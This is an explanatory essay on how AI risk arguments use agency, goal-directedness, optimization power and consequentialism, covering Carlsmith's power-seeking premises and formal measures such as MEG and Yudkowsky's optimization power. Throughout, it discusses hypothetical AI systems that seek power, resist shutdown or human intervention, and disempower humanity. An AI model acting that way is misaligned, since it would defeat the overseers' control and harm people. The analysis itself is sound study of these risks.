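# Agentic planning, goal-directedness, optimization power and consequentialism in arguments about AI risk

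## Four properties that arguments about AI risk run together

Arguments that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could escape human control usually depend on the AI being a system that plans, pursues goals, optimizes, or chooses actions for their consequences. Writers on AI risk use these four descriptions almost interchangeably, but the descriptions refer to different properties, and a system can have one of them without the others.

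Suppose a language model, a program trained to continue text, is given the opening words "The following is a statement of an excellent business plan:" and produces an excellent plan. One writer might call the model a planner because it produced a plan. Another might call it goal-directed because every paragraph of the text bears on making a profit. A third might call it an optimizer because a random string of words would almost never make as good a plan. Each description is partly right, but readers may infer more from it than the case supports, for instance that the model wants the business to succeed or would work around anyone who tried to close it. The prompt comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021). The paper counts a system as an agentic planner only if it generates plans in order to select outputs that promote its objectives,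 so producing a plan is not enough. Carlsmith adds that a language model might do something like planning while it composes its text, and that the text alone might not reveal this.

Goal-directedness is a pattern in behaviour. A system has it when an observer can predict well what the system does by supposing that it pursues some goal. Optimization power concerns results. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) defines it as how improbable an outcome at least as good as the actual one would have been without the process, according to a given ranking of outcomes. Consequentialist cognition is a way of choosing, in which a system takes an action because it forecasts that the action will lead to an outcome it prefers. This definition comes from *Consequentialist cognition*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, and is unrelated to the ethical theory of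 consequentialism. Agentic planning means using a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives.

In this literature, "consequentialism" also means caring, at least in part, about the effects of one's actions on the world. "Outcome-focused motivation" is a clearer name for this.

Careful writers also switch between these notions. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, Grey and Segerie (2025) define agency as observable goal-directed behaviour, in which a system keeps steering outcomes toward a target despite obstacles. They deliberately leave internal states out of the definition. The next paragraph refers to "autonomous optimization", and a caption then presents AlphaZero, a game-playing program that searches through possible moves before it picks one, as the archetype of a consequentialist agent that maximizes a utility function. The switch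 is hard to notice because AlphaZero has all four properties. It reliably steers toward a win, wins where random play almost never would, predicts where its moves lead, and plays the move that the search favours. Most systems do not have all four, and a conclusion drawn from AlphaZero may fail for a system that has only one of them.

"Goal-directedness" itself has several meanings. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to pursue a given goal. By that definition, a weak chess program that uses all its resources and capabilities is more goal-directed than a strong one that leaves half its search time unused, even if the strong one wins more games. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) calls the concept vague and argues that this matters because the case for risk depends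 on two claims. Economic pressure may well favour systems that are goal-directed in some sense, and systems that are goal-directed in some sense may well be dangerous. Unless the two senses match, these claims don't show that companies will build dangerous systems.

### Policies, world models and utility functions

Some terms from the mathematics of decision-making help keep these properties apart. A policy is the rule that maps what a system has observed to what it does. The rule may involve chance, and it can be as simple as "if the room is cold, turn on the heating". A world model is an internal representation that a system can use to work out what its actions would cause. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) divides a world model into an account of which observations each state of the world produces and an account of how actions change that state. Either part can be wrong. Levine imagines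 a delivery drone that sets a pizza down in traffic because its map labels a highway as the customer's address. The drone's goal is harmless, and the error is entirely in its world model.

A utility function assigns a number to each possible course of events, with higher numbers for better ones. An expected utility maximizer always picks the action with the highest average utility, weighted by probability, according to one fixed utility function. Suppose the drone's utility function gives 10 to a hot pizza at the door, 6 to a cold one and 0 to no pizza. A short route over a windy ridge has a 70% chance of delivering the pizza hot and otherwise loses it, so its expected utility is 7. A long route around the ridge always delivers the pizza cold, for an expected utility of 6, so the maximizer flies over the ridge. If stronger wind cuts the short route's chance of success to 50%, its expected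 utility falls to 5 and the maximizer goes around.

A system can have a policy without predicting outcomes or ranking them. The heating rule, for example, does neither. A system can also have goals without strictly maximizing expected utility. Grace points out that exact maximization is computationally intractable, so no physical system does it, including people. Carlsmith set out to make the case for concern without relying on exact maximization.

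### The power-seeking argument

Carlsmith's argument has six premises about the period up to 2070. Each premise after the first takes the earlier ones as given.

1. It will become possible and financially feasible to build AI systems that combine advanced capabilities, agentic planning and strategic awareness.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. It will be much harder to build them so that they would never seek power in unintended ways, on any input they would meet in use, than to build ones that would do so but still look attractive to deploy.
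4. Some deployed systems will in fact seek power in unintended and high-impact ways, causing, say, more than a trillion dollars of damage between them.
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

A system has "advanced capabilities" if it outperforms the best humans at tasks that give significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. It has "strategic awareness" if its world model represents with reasonable accuracy the effects of gaining and keeping power over people. The unintended power-seeking in premises 3 and 4 has to arise from problems with the system's objectives, so a bug that happened to give a program more computing power would not count. In April 2021,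 Carlsmith assigned rough probabilities to the premises and estimated about a 5 percent chance that all of them were true. By May 2022 he had raised the estimate to above 10 percent.

The first premise includes agency, even though a machine could do enormous damage without planning anything. Carlsmith's reason is that a system that plans to keep its power would treat human intervention as an obstacle and look for ways around it. The damage from a plane crash or a nuclear meltdown is passive. Contamination is hard to clean up, but it does not resist the cleanup. Similarly, an AI system that does not seek power can do only as much harm as its existing power allows, and it will not try to keep that power when people intervene. Carlsmith finds it hard to see why people would fail to notice and contain such a problem before it threatened everyone. Pathogens and computer viruses are closer to a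 power-seeking system than nuclear waste is, since selection or design has shaped them to spread, but they too lack the intelligence and the kind of agency that Carlsmith has in mind.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes the theoretical possibility of "oracles", systems that answer questions at a superhuman level but pursue no goals of their own. It also forecasts that the most consequential systems will probably be autonomous agents. If companies built only oracles, premises 3 to 5 would lose their main support, however capable the oracles were. People could still use the oracles' answers to do harm, but that risk belongs to a different argument.

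The step from faulty objectives to power-seeking relies on instrumental convergence, the claim that many different goals give reason to seek the same means, such as resources and power. Grace gives the example of two people, one who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Both would be satisfied if everything were a red cube, but each project takes energy, so the two people are rivals if energy is scarce. The same reasoning is supposed to show that an AI system could come into conflict with people over things both can use, even if it doesn't hate anyone or value power for its own sake.

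In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) distinguishes two claims. The first is that power would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of intelligent agents would therefore be likely to pursue it. Nick Bostrom, whose 2012 formulation is the standard one, inferred the second from the first. Thorstad objects that agents have many goals and will not sacrifice all the others to one. Money would help with much of what Thorstad wants, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, other people's welfare and the rule of law. The first claim is much easier to grant, given that Carlsmith defines power as roughly whatever helps a wide variety of agents pursue a wide variety of objectives. On that definition the usefulness of power is close to a truism, so the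 second claim is the one that needs defending. Carlsmith has moved in the same direction as Thorstad, conceding in a 2025 essay having left instrumental convergence "too amorphous" in earlier work. The essay holds that some incentive to seek power is not enough, and that the question is how the system's options and motivations add up as a whole.

Both claims also depend on an unstated condition, that the system's behaviour responds somehow to what is useful. Otherwise, the fact that power would be useful for some goal makes no difference to what the system does. A falling rock would "benefit" from having obstacles out of its way, but it does nothing to remove them. Arbital points out that anyone who predicts that an agent will do X because X leads to the outcome it prefers is already assuming that the agent can connect the two. The argument therefore needs some notion of agency, and Carlsmith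 chose agentic planning. He allows that one could state the worry in other terms, by asking directly how a given kind of training will generalize to new situations, but thinks the argument is strongest when it relies on an expectation that something like agentic planning will develop.

Carlsmith warns that "muddyness about abstractions in this vicinity is one of my top candidates" for how arguments of this type might mislead. Carlsmith keeps the concepts anyway, on the grounds that much of the worry about power-seeking AI draws on something like them, and expects many of them to change as people gain experience with advanced systems. Confusion about these concepts can lead people to overestimate or underestimate the risk. Someone who hears that a language model "plans" may conclude that it schemes, while someone who hears a thermostat called "goal-directed" may conclude that goal-directed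 machines are nothing to worry about.

### Seven test systems

A good way to find out what a word commits its user to is to try it on the same few cases each time. These seven have the four properties in different combinations, and some of them are contentious:

- A thermostat turns the heating on when the room is colder than a set temperature and off when it is warmer.
- A forest fire spreads from almost any starting point toward the same burnt result, which is why Grace often uses fires as an example of something that meets many proposed definitions of agency without being an agent.
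- Natural selection has produced spiders whose webs catch prey, with no mind and no model of the world, because the DNA that built successful spiders is the DNA that got copied.
- A chess program that searches ahead works through its possible moves and the opponent's replies, and plays the move with the best expected result.
- A house-tidying machine, which Grace imagines, consists only of a huge number of if-then reflexes, each linking a position of its body to a movement, and together they leave the house tidy.
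- A language model asked for a plan writes one out and stops, and whether anything comes of it is up to someone else.
- A language-model agent told to finish a week-long coding job, an example adapted from Carlsmith's later essay, has to write, run and correct code over many steps until the software works.

The coding agent is close to current practice. AI researchers measure a system's "time horizon", the length of task it completes about half the time, in the hours a skilled person would need. Levine reports that the horizon on a suite of software tasks had reached about sixteen hours by May 2026. It had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and faster in recent years. A little over one more doubling would bring it to a forty-hour working week.

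Levine also places a thermostat, a chess engine and a human on a single scale of agency, and asks what increases along it. Natural selection is hard to place on any such scale. It has produced whole organisms without predicting anything, while even a modest chess program predicts the result of every move it considers but affects nothing outside the game.

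## Goal-directedness as a pattern in behaviour

Most formal work on goal-directedness draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose *True Believers* (1981) describes three ways to predict what a thing will do. From the "physical stance", an observer reasons from its material and the laws of physics. From the "design stance", the observer ignores the material and assumes the thing will work as designed, which is how people predict when an alarm clock will ring. From the "intentional stance", the observer treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and expects it to act on those beliefs and desires.

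Chess shows why the intentional stance is useful. A typical position allows many legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen are worth considering. An observer who assumes that the opponent wants to win can rule out the rest, even without knowing whether the opponent is a person or a program.

The obvious worry is that anything's behaviour can be predicted by attributing beliefs and desires to it. Dennett imagines someone who credits a lectern with the belief that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and the desire to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but everyone already knew that it would, and the beliefs and desires were made up afterwards to fit. An attributed goal counts only if it helps the observer predict behaviour better than they could without it. Measuring goal-directedness this way requires specifying how the observer would predict behaviour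 without the goal, and the two best-known proposals do this differently.

### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, set the goal hypothesis against a mechanical one. A "device" hypothesis describes a system directly by a rule from inputs to outputs. An "agent" hypothesis describes it by a goal, and expects the actions that best serve that goal, with some rate of error. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, then gives the probability that the system is an agent. If both hypotheses start out equally likely, the formula is

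$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{behaviour})=\frac{M_g}{M_g+M_d}$$

Here $M_g$ is the probability of the observed behaviour under the agent hypothesis, averaged over all the candidate goals, and $M_d$ is its probability under the device hypothesis, averaged over all the candidate rules. Because of this averaging, a family of rules that could have produced almost any behaviour gives only a little probability to the behaviour that occurred, so its flexibility is no advantage.

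The three researchers tried this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The triangle could be an agent heading for one of the balloons, or a device following a rule that set its next move by what was directly in front of it and which way it had last moved. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 900 to 1 in favour of an agent. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, they were more than 200 million to 1 in favour of a device. A trip to the blue balloon took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, but it still strongly favoured an agent, because the balloon was so hard to reach that reaching it outweighed the detours. Random movement fitted both hypotheses badly and was rated 92% likely to come from a device.

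Two of the other runs show how much the answer depends on the list of hypotheses. In one, the triangle seemed to switch to a different balloon partway. The agent hypothesis easily beat the device hypothesis when it allowed the goal to change, but lost when it didn't. In the other run, the triangle followed the walls. A reflex to turn on meeting a wall predicted its path far better than any goal on the list, but those goals were all balloons, so the comparison never tested a goal such as avoiding walls.

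Orseau and colleagues also discuss three of Dennett's examples informally. Newton's laws directly predict the curved path of a falling stone, while saying that the stone "wants to reach the ground" leaves that path unexplained. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "if it is colder than the setting, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The last example is the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network is entirely reactive, picking moves without searching ahead, yet by this test it is a clear case of an agent. "It wants to win" is short and predicts well, while a mechanical description would be mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers.

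### A measure with degrees

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) compares the goal hypothesis with pure chance instead of with a set of mechanical rules, and calls the resulting score maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG).

Their running example is a mouse in the middle of a grid with a piece of cheese to its left or its right, each equally likely. The mouse notices which side the cheese is on and moves one way or the other. Suppose that the goal in question gives utility +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. An observer who assumed that the mouse pursued this goal perfectly would be making too strong an assumption, because clumsy agents have goals too. So the measure considers every level of success the mouse could have. For each level it takes the policy that achieves exactly that average utility and is otherwise as random as possible. ("Entropy"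 is a measure of randomness, and choosing the most random policy keeps further assumptions out.) This gives a family of predictions that runs from "always toward the cheese" through a coin flip to "always away from it". The score is the margin by which the best prediction in the family beats blind guessing:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi'\in\Pi_U}\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi'(D\mid \mathrm{Pa}_D)-\log\frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right]$$

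- $\pi$ is the system's actual policy, and $U$ is the utility function for the goal in question.
- $\Pi_U$ is the family of predictions just described, $\pi'$ is one member of it, and "max" means that the best predictor in the family sets the score.
- $D$ is a decision, such as left or right, and the sum runs over all the decisions the system makes.
- $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ stands for what the decision depends on, which for the mouse is the side the cheese is on. So $\pi'(D\mid \mathrm{Pa}_D)$ is the probability that the prediction gave to the action the system took.
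- $|\mathrm{dom}(D)|$ is the number of available actions, so the last term is the logarithm of the probability that a blind guess would give to that action.
- $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over what happens when the system follows its actual policy.

In a simple example, a mouse makes one decision between two actions, and it moves toward the cheese nine times in ten. The best prediction in the family also gives that move a probability of 0.9. Logarithms to base 2 give the score in bits, where one bit is the information in a fair coin flip. The prediction's average log-probability is 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1, or about −0.47, while blind guessing gets log₂ ½, or −1. The score is the difference, 0.53 bits.

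| Chance of the goalward action | Best prediction (average log₂) | Blind guess | Score in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 0.8 | −0.72 | −1 | 0.28 |
| 0.9 | −0.47 | −1 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms for the 0.8 case and get 0.19, the same quantity in a different unit. The score is far from linear in reliability, and nearly half of its possible range comes from the step from 0.9 to 1, because a wrong move from a system that seldom makes one is very surprising.

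A mouse that moves *away* from the cheese nine times in ten also scores 0.53. The measure reflects how unlikely it is that the relation between behaviour and cheese is accidental, whether the mouse approaches the cheese or avoids it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that the score can be made negative for a policy that does worse than chance, but they leave this out for simplicity.

They prove that the units of utility make no difference to the score. By contrast, plugging a utility function straight into the standard formula for noisy choice would make the mouse look more goal-directed if someone wrote +2 and −2 instead of +1 and −1. They also prove that the score is never negative, that random behaviour scores zero, and that a system scores zero for any goal it cannot affect.

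Scores add up over decisions, so a total means little without the number of decisions. A mouse that makes a hundred separate choices and gets 80% of them right scores about 28 bits, while a mouse that makes one choice and gets it right scores 1. The first mouse has given an observer more evidence, but we wouldn't call it more single-minded.

### What a thermostat scores

Suppose a thermostat takes regular readings and the room is too cold at half of them. At each reading it can turn the heating on or off. Measured against the goal of moving the room toward the set temperature, a working thermostat scores 1 bit per reading. If a sticky switch makes it do the wrong thing at one reading in ten, whether the room is cold or warm, it scores 0.53 bits. If the switch is stuck on, the thermostat does the right thing whenever the room is cold, but it scores 0 because its behaviour doesn't depend on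 what the goal requires.

But the stuck thermostat scores perfectly if its goal is to make the room as hot as possible. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) makes this point with a broken thermostat and with a rock whose "goal" is to convince all observers that it is a rock. When the goal is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues take the best score over a class of utility functions, so the result depends on which functions the class includes. If it includes utility functions over the system's own actions, every policy without randomness gets the maximum score. This is related to the proof that any policy maximizes some utility function. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it writes would not be very insightful. The utility functions have to be about something outside the system, such as where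 the mouse ends up.

A thermostat can get full marks, but only in a tiny range of situations, with two actions and one thing to sense. Dennett imagines improving it step by step. It gets an eye to see when people are shivering, and enough knowledge of geography to conclude that a room in Winnipeg in December is probably cold. It starts to choose the boiler's fuel, buy it from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the weather stripping. The device improves without suddenly acquiring a goal at any step, and the single supposition that it keeps the room warm lets us predict a growing variety of its behaviour.

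Jonathan Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* contains a similar idea, called a "unity condition". A hungry animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different sensory inputs. No single chemical explanation covers just those behaviours, but "it wants food and does what it thinks will get food" does. A single mechanism explains everything a simple thermostat does, so mentioning a goal adds almost nothing. This explains why the thermostat feels like a borderline case even though its score is perfect.

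We also can't tell from a high score how the system produces the behaviour. Rohin Shah's *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018) compares two tic-tac-toe players. One works through the possible continuations and picks the best move, while the other plays the move listed for each position in a table. If the table holds the moves that the first player would choose, the two play identically, and any measure based on their play must give them the same score. But if the rules are reversed so that three in a row loses, the first player adapts and still plays perfectly, while the second keeps making rows of three and loses to almost anyone.

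Shah concludes that calling something goal-directed is a prediction about how it will behave in new circumstances. MEG does not capture this, because it scores behaviour only in the situations that the system meets. MacDermott and colleagues point out that, as a result, two policies that differ only in their first step can get very different scores, because that step can lead them to different parts of their environment. They suggest that future work could intervene on the environment and see which goals still predict behaviour.

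Intervention also helps tell ends from means. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's actions affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, it scores at least as high for some goal about tomorrow as for any goal about next week. A means that the system always needs is thus indistinguishable from an end. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two in a small language model, GPT-OSS-20B, that was navigating grid mazes. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key every time, so the key could have been its goal. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model picked up the key in only 17% of runs, so it had mostly been treating the key as a means. Even so, 75% of its mistaken moves in that maze went toward the useless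 key, so the key's usefulness doesn't fully explain why the model moved toward it.

### Can anyone measure it objectively?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that goal-directedness has no objective measure. They mainly criticise the measure of MacDermott and colleagues. Some of their examples challenge its formula, and others challenge the concept of goal-directedness itself.

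In Rajcic and Søgaard's first example, the cheese is gone, so a mouse that wanders at random does as well as one that searches. They argue that if being goal-directed means that the hypothesis of optimal pursuit fits the behaviour, then every agent is goal-directed toward everything it can't influence. This is a fair objection to the verbal definition, but the formula avoids it. When all policies bring the same utility, the only prediction left in the family is the coin flip, which is also the baseline for the score, so every mouse scores 0. Rajcic and Søgaard grant this in a footnote, but reply that since 0 is also the highest score available, all behaviours are still *equally* goal-directed toward the cheese. That is true in the sense that none of the behaviours gives any evidence of a goal.

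The example shows a limitation of the score, since a mouse that would run to cheese as soon as some appeared gets the same 0 as a mouse with no interest in cheese. MacDermott and colleagues accept this, and describe their score as the evidence of goal-directedness that a given set of variables provides. A low score may only mean that the system had no chance in that situation to show what it would do.

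Rajcic and Søgaard then replace the cheese with a black hole. Whether the mouse goes left or right, it ends up in the hole, so random behaviour again looks optimal. They suspect that the proof about goals a system cannot affect may not cover this case, because the mouse's choice does affect its path. But if utility depends only on ending up in the hole, only one level of success is possible, so the score is 0, as before. The result changes if the modeller lets utility depend on the route as well, because a mouse that always goes left might then be pursuing the goal of falling in from the left. The formula still works in this case, but the same behaviour can get a different score depending on what the modeller has chosen to include in the utility function.

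Adding a second mouse creates a bigger problem for the measure. Both mice smell the cheese, watch each other and move at the same time. If they are competing, the best move for each depends on what the other will do. When one mouse heads away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. The causal diagrams behind the measure cannot contain loops, and Rajcic and Søgaard argue that the game-theoretic ways around this become unmanageable as the number of possible decisions grows. A defender of the measure can treat one mouse as part of the environment, with a fixed policy, and score the other as usual. This works as long as the first mouse's policy stays the same, but it fails once the two adapt to each other. That is a serious gap for measuring AI systems that interact with people or other AI systems.

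Unlike the objections above, which apply only to particular formulas, the problem of granularity applies to the idea of goal-directedness itself. A mouse that goes after a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, something similar such as cream cheese, or only relief from hunger. Any description of a goal can be made more specific by adding a condition, as "win the match" can become "win the match in under an hour", and the same behaviour often fits both versions.

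An experiment by MacDermott and colleagues illustrates the problem, though they present it as a result about task difficulty. They used a grid with a cliff along one edge, widened the goal region from one square to four, and scored how goal-directed the optimal policy was for each width. Measured against the true goal, "reach any of these squares", the score fell from 37.8 to 18.9 (in natural-log units), because more policies would reach an easier goal. When the researchers instead had an algorithm search for the utility function that fitted best, the score for the widest region was 35.4. The policy always went to the nearest goal squares, so "reach the nearest squares" predicted its behaviour better than the goal it was built to pursue. The narrower goal therefore scored higher than the true one, and nothing in the observed behaviour could have corrected the error.

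An observer can try to tell the two goals apart by changing the situation. If the nearest squares are blocked, a policy that is optimal for the wider goal will go to another square, while a policy that really had the narrow goal would not settle for that. Similarly, an observer could replace a mouse's cheese with cream cheese and see what the mouse does. If two descriptions of a goal make the same predictions in every possible situation, an observer does not need to choose between them. But nobody can try every situation, and the untried ones may be those that matter. Rajcic and Søgaard mention a mouse that has learned to find cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. As long as everything yellow in its world is cheese, no test in that world will distinguish the two goals.

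Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that looking inside a system can settle such cases, because very different mechanisms can pursue the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two artificial tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights (the numbers set by training) which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. But this kind of information is especially hard to find in raw weights. Arghal and colleagues instead looked at the activity inside their maze-running model while it worked, and could decode a rough map of the model's position and the goal's location. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. So researchers can read some goal-relevant information from a model's internal activity, at least when they already know the goal.

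Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a goal-directedness score describes how well a formal model fits a system, and doesn't reveal an underlying property of the system. Dennett would accept the first half. In his account, having a goal is just being successfully predictable from the intentional stance. Adopting the stance is optional, but whether its predictions succeed is a "perfectly objective" matter.

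Dennett defends this view against a thought experiment from the philosopher Robert Nozick. Imagine Martians who can predict everything people do by tracking every particle. They can predict humans without attributing beliefs and desires to them, just as an engineer can predict a thermostat. This suggests that people may have goals only in the eyes of less intelligent observers. Dennett answers with a prediction contest. A woman picks up the phone and tells her husband to bring wine, since he is coming home within the hour with his boss. A human listener predicts that a car will soon stop in the drive and that two people will get out, one of them with a bottle. A Martian can reach the same prediction only by calculating every turn and near-collision on the way. If the Martian doesn't see people as having goals, the human's success looks like magic. Dennett concludes that the human used a real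 pattern in people's behaviour, which the Martian has missed.

Orseau and colleagues' account depends more on the observer. They call their probability subjective, and it depends on the observer's computing power. An observer with unlimited computing power can always describe an agent as a device that contains a general-purpose planner plus a goal. That description is longer than "it wants to win", but only by a fixed amount, so the advantage of the agent hypothesis is limited. To avoid this, they suggest a prior that also takes into account how long a description takes to run.

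Abel and colleagues offer a middle position to those who think agency can be measured. They argue that any measurement of it depends on a reference frame, a set of prior choices such as where the system ends and its environment begins, and which goals count as meaningful. Speed is similar in that a passenger can be still relative to the train and moving fast relative to the track, and both measurements are objective once the frame is stated. The comparison makes goal-directedness seem slightly better understood than it is, because physicists also have exact rules for converting between frames, while Abel and colleagues have not yet defined theirs mathematically. They also leave open how to choose among frames, although they suggest predictive power as one criterion.

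Rajcic and Søgaard say they are open to using such measures as tools, provided researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures only where those assumptions fit. The practical disagreement is therefore smaller than their title suggests.

The dispute affects how far a goal can be trusted to predict what an AI system will do next. Shah distinguishes two reasons why "it is pursuing a goal" might be the best available model of a system. The model may be accurate and precise, even in new situations, or observers may know too little about the system to have a better one. People once explained wind and rain by the wishes of gods, and dropped those explanations when they found better ones. OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota 2, is a more recent example. "It is trying to win" predicts much of its play, but someone who knows that it learned by playing against itself can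 also predict where it will fail, for instance against tactics that never came up in training, such as standing still to turn invisible.

Arguments about AI risk often predict that a system will resist being switched off because it could not achieve its goal once off. They assume that describing the system as pursuing a goal, which fits its familiar behaviour, will also fit a situation in which nobody has yet seen it act. This is reasonable if the description fits because the system really steers toward the goal across many kinds of situation. But Shah argues that people should be much less certain about extreme cases if "pursuing a goal" is only the default description of anything that does impressive things for unknown reasons.

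## Optimization power as a measure of how far outcomes are steered

A goal-directedness score depends on how well a goal predicts what a system does. Optimization power depends only on how things turn out. To calculate it, Yudkowsky ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst, finds the share of them that are at least as good as the one that occurred, and takes minus the base-2 logarithm of that share:

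$$\mathrm{OP}(x)=-\log_2 P(\text{an outcome at least as good as }x)$$

Here $x$ is the outcome that occurred, and $P$ is a probability calculated as if the process were absent. If all outcomes are equally likely, $P$ for a set of outcomes is that set's share of all outcomes.

A panel of ten on/off switches has 1,024 possible settings, all equally likely if nobody touches it, and someone ranks them without ties. A process that leaves the panel in the best setting scores −log₂(1/1,024), or 10 bits. Any of the top eight settings scores at least −log₂(8/1,024), or 7 bits. The 512th setting scores 1 bit and the worst scores 0. Each extra bit halves the size of the target. Someone who flips the switches blindly will average about 1.4 bits, because they will sometimes land near the top, so a low score from a single result is not evidence of steering.

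The score does not depend on how much the outcome matters. *Measuring Optimization Power* gives the example of a switch whose setting decides whether the world survives. If the switch was equally likely to be in either position, setting it correctly scores 1 bit, the same as turning a coin heads up.

The score also depends heavily on the ranking and on the default probabilities, meaning the chances of each outcome without the process. Suppose that the panel ends up with all ten switches on:

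| How the observer ranks "all on" | Default chance that each switch is on | Score in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Best of all settings | 50% | 10 |
| Tied for best, because only the first switch matters | 50% | 1 |
| Worst of all settings | 50% | 0 |
| Best of all settings | 90% | 1.5 |
| Best of all settings | 10% | 33.2 |

Anyone who picks the ranking after seeing the result can give any result a high score. For example, a ranking that puts whatever sequence thirty coin tosses produced first gives that sequence 30 bits. *Measuring Optimization Power* therefore requires that stating a process's goal and how powerful it is shorten the total description of what happens, a condition much like the one in Orseau and colleagues' test for agents. Naming a random sequence as the goal takes as many bits as describing the tosses, so it doesn't shorten the description.

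If the ranking is fixed in advance, a high score is evidence that an optimizer was at work. The strength of this evidence depends on how well an optimizer would have scored. One reader of the post described a situation where any optimizer would score at least 100 bits. A 10-bit result would then be evidence against an optimizer, even though chance would do that well only once in 1,024 tries. *What is optimization power, formally?* (2014) argues that the definition only expresses how to make such inferences and doesn't help identify the pace of AI development.

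### High scores without skill

Yudkowsky wanted to base an account of intelligence on optimization power, but did not equate the two. *Measuring Optimization Power* defines intelligence as *efficient* optimization across many domains. Readers of the post soon produced cases in which a system's optimization power does not match its intelligence.

In one of these cases, somebody tells a fool the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. The fool is no cleverer than before, but can now bring about many outcomes that Einstein can't, and so has far more optimization power. Another reader described the reverse, a vastly intelligent AI that can't steer any outcomes because its computer has sensors and electricity but no internet connection, no robot arm and nobody to talk to. Like the fool, a mediocre AI model gains optimization power without becoming more intelligent when a company gives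 it a large budget and administrator access to thousands of computers.

A third reader imagined an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin not land heads on its next toss. The AI vaporizes the coin. To make sure it wasn't tricked, it then builds a Dyson sphere, a structure around a star that captures its energy, and uses that energy to keep checking that the coin is gone. An ordinary toss would have avoided heads about half the time, so the AI's actions score about 1 bit. The Dyson sphere adds nothing to the score because the ranking has only two levels, heads and not heads, and building the sphere doesn't move the outcome from one to the other.

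A different ranking would give a different score. If the observer ranks outcomes by how certain it is that the coin will not land heads, the checking adds something to the score. If the observer ranks them by how much machinery surrounds the star, the score is enormous. So the measure captures what happened to the star only if the observer thought to rank outcomes that way. This is a serious limitation for arguments about AI risk, where much of the feared damage is a side effect of pursuing an unrelated goal.

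The best-known counterexample compares two tasks. The first is to write 10 million bits with every neighbouring pair the same. Only two strings qualify, all 0s and all 1s, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. The second is to write 10 million bits that sound like a nice song when played as an MP3 file. Many more strings qualify, so success scores fewer bits. But a few lines of code can do the first task, while the second takes far more work.

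Yudkowsky replied that a task like the first seems easy because people immediately see a short program that solves it. Someone who could only submit random strings and be told whether each was right would need longer to find one of the two correct strings than to find a song. On this view, what people find impressive depends in a complicated way on how human minds search, and optimization power is a simpler underlying notion. The reply is consistent, but in making it Yudkowsky concedes that an observer can infer very little about the ability behind a result from the number of bits.

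A comment in *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), a later forum discussion, illustrates the problem with two tasks that a random guess is equally likely to solve. Finding the one 300-bit number that completes a sum scores 300 bits, and so does finding the one combination of true and false values for 300 variables that makes a logical formula true. Schoolchildren learn a method for the sum, but nobody knows a method for the formula that stays fast as such formulas get longer. A system that had one would be much more powerful than a calculator.

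Another objection in *How to measure optimisation power* is that a program that blindly tries every possibility gets the maximum score if it has unlimited time. Defenders answered that real systems never have unlimited time. If someone is going to destroy an AI in a year, and it is still searching when the year ends, it has achieved nothing and scores zero. This answer works if the score belongs to a program running on specific hardware with a specific deadline, in which case an algorithm on its own has no optimization power.

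A result can also be rare without being much more valuable than common ones. Suppose every solution to a problem has a value between 0 and 1, and half of them have a value of at least 0.99. One bit of optimization is enough to get a solution in that half, and a hundred more bits can add at most 0.01. Anyone who expects a stronger optimizer to transform some part of the world is assuming that there is still a lot to gain there.

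### Attempts to repair the formula

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) includes the default probabilities in the definition and scores an action by the average score of its possible outcomes, which reduces the role of luck. A machine that reaches the best of eight states that are equally likely by default half the time, and the second best otherwise, scores 3 or 2 bits on a single run and 2.5 on average. The total over several runs is a different quantity, because a machine that solves a 3-bit puzzle twice totals 6 bits without becoming a stronger puzzle solver.

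Choosing the default is harder than including it in the formula. A reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* pointed out that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. The same taco should therefore score higher in the desert, but calculating how much higher requires knowing how likely tacos are in each place by default. The reader argued that working this out is basically the whole problem, since it amounts to already knowing what makes some tasks harder than others.

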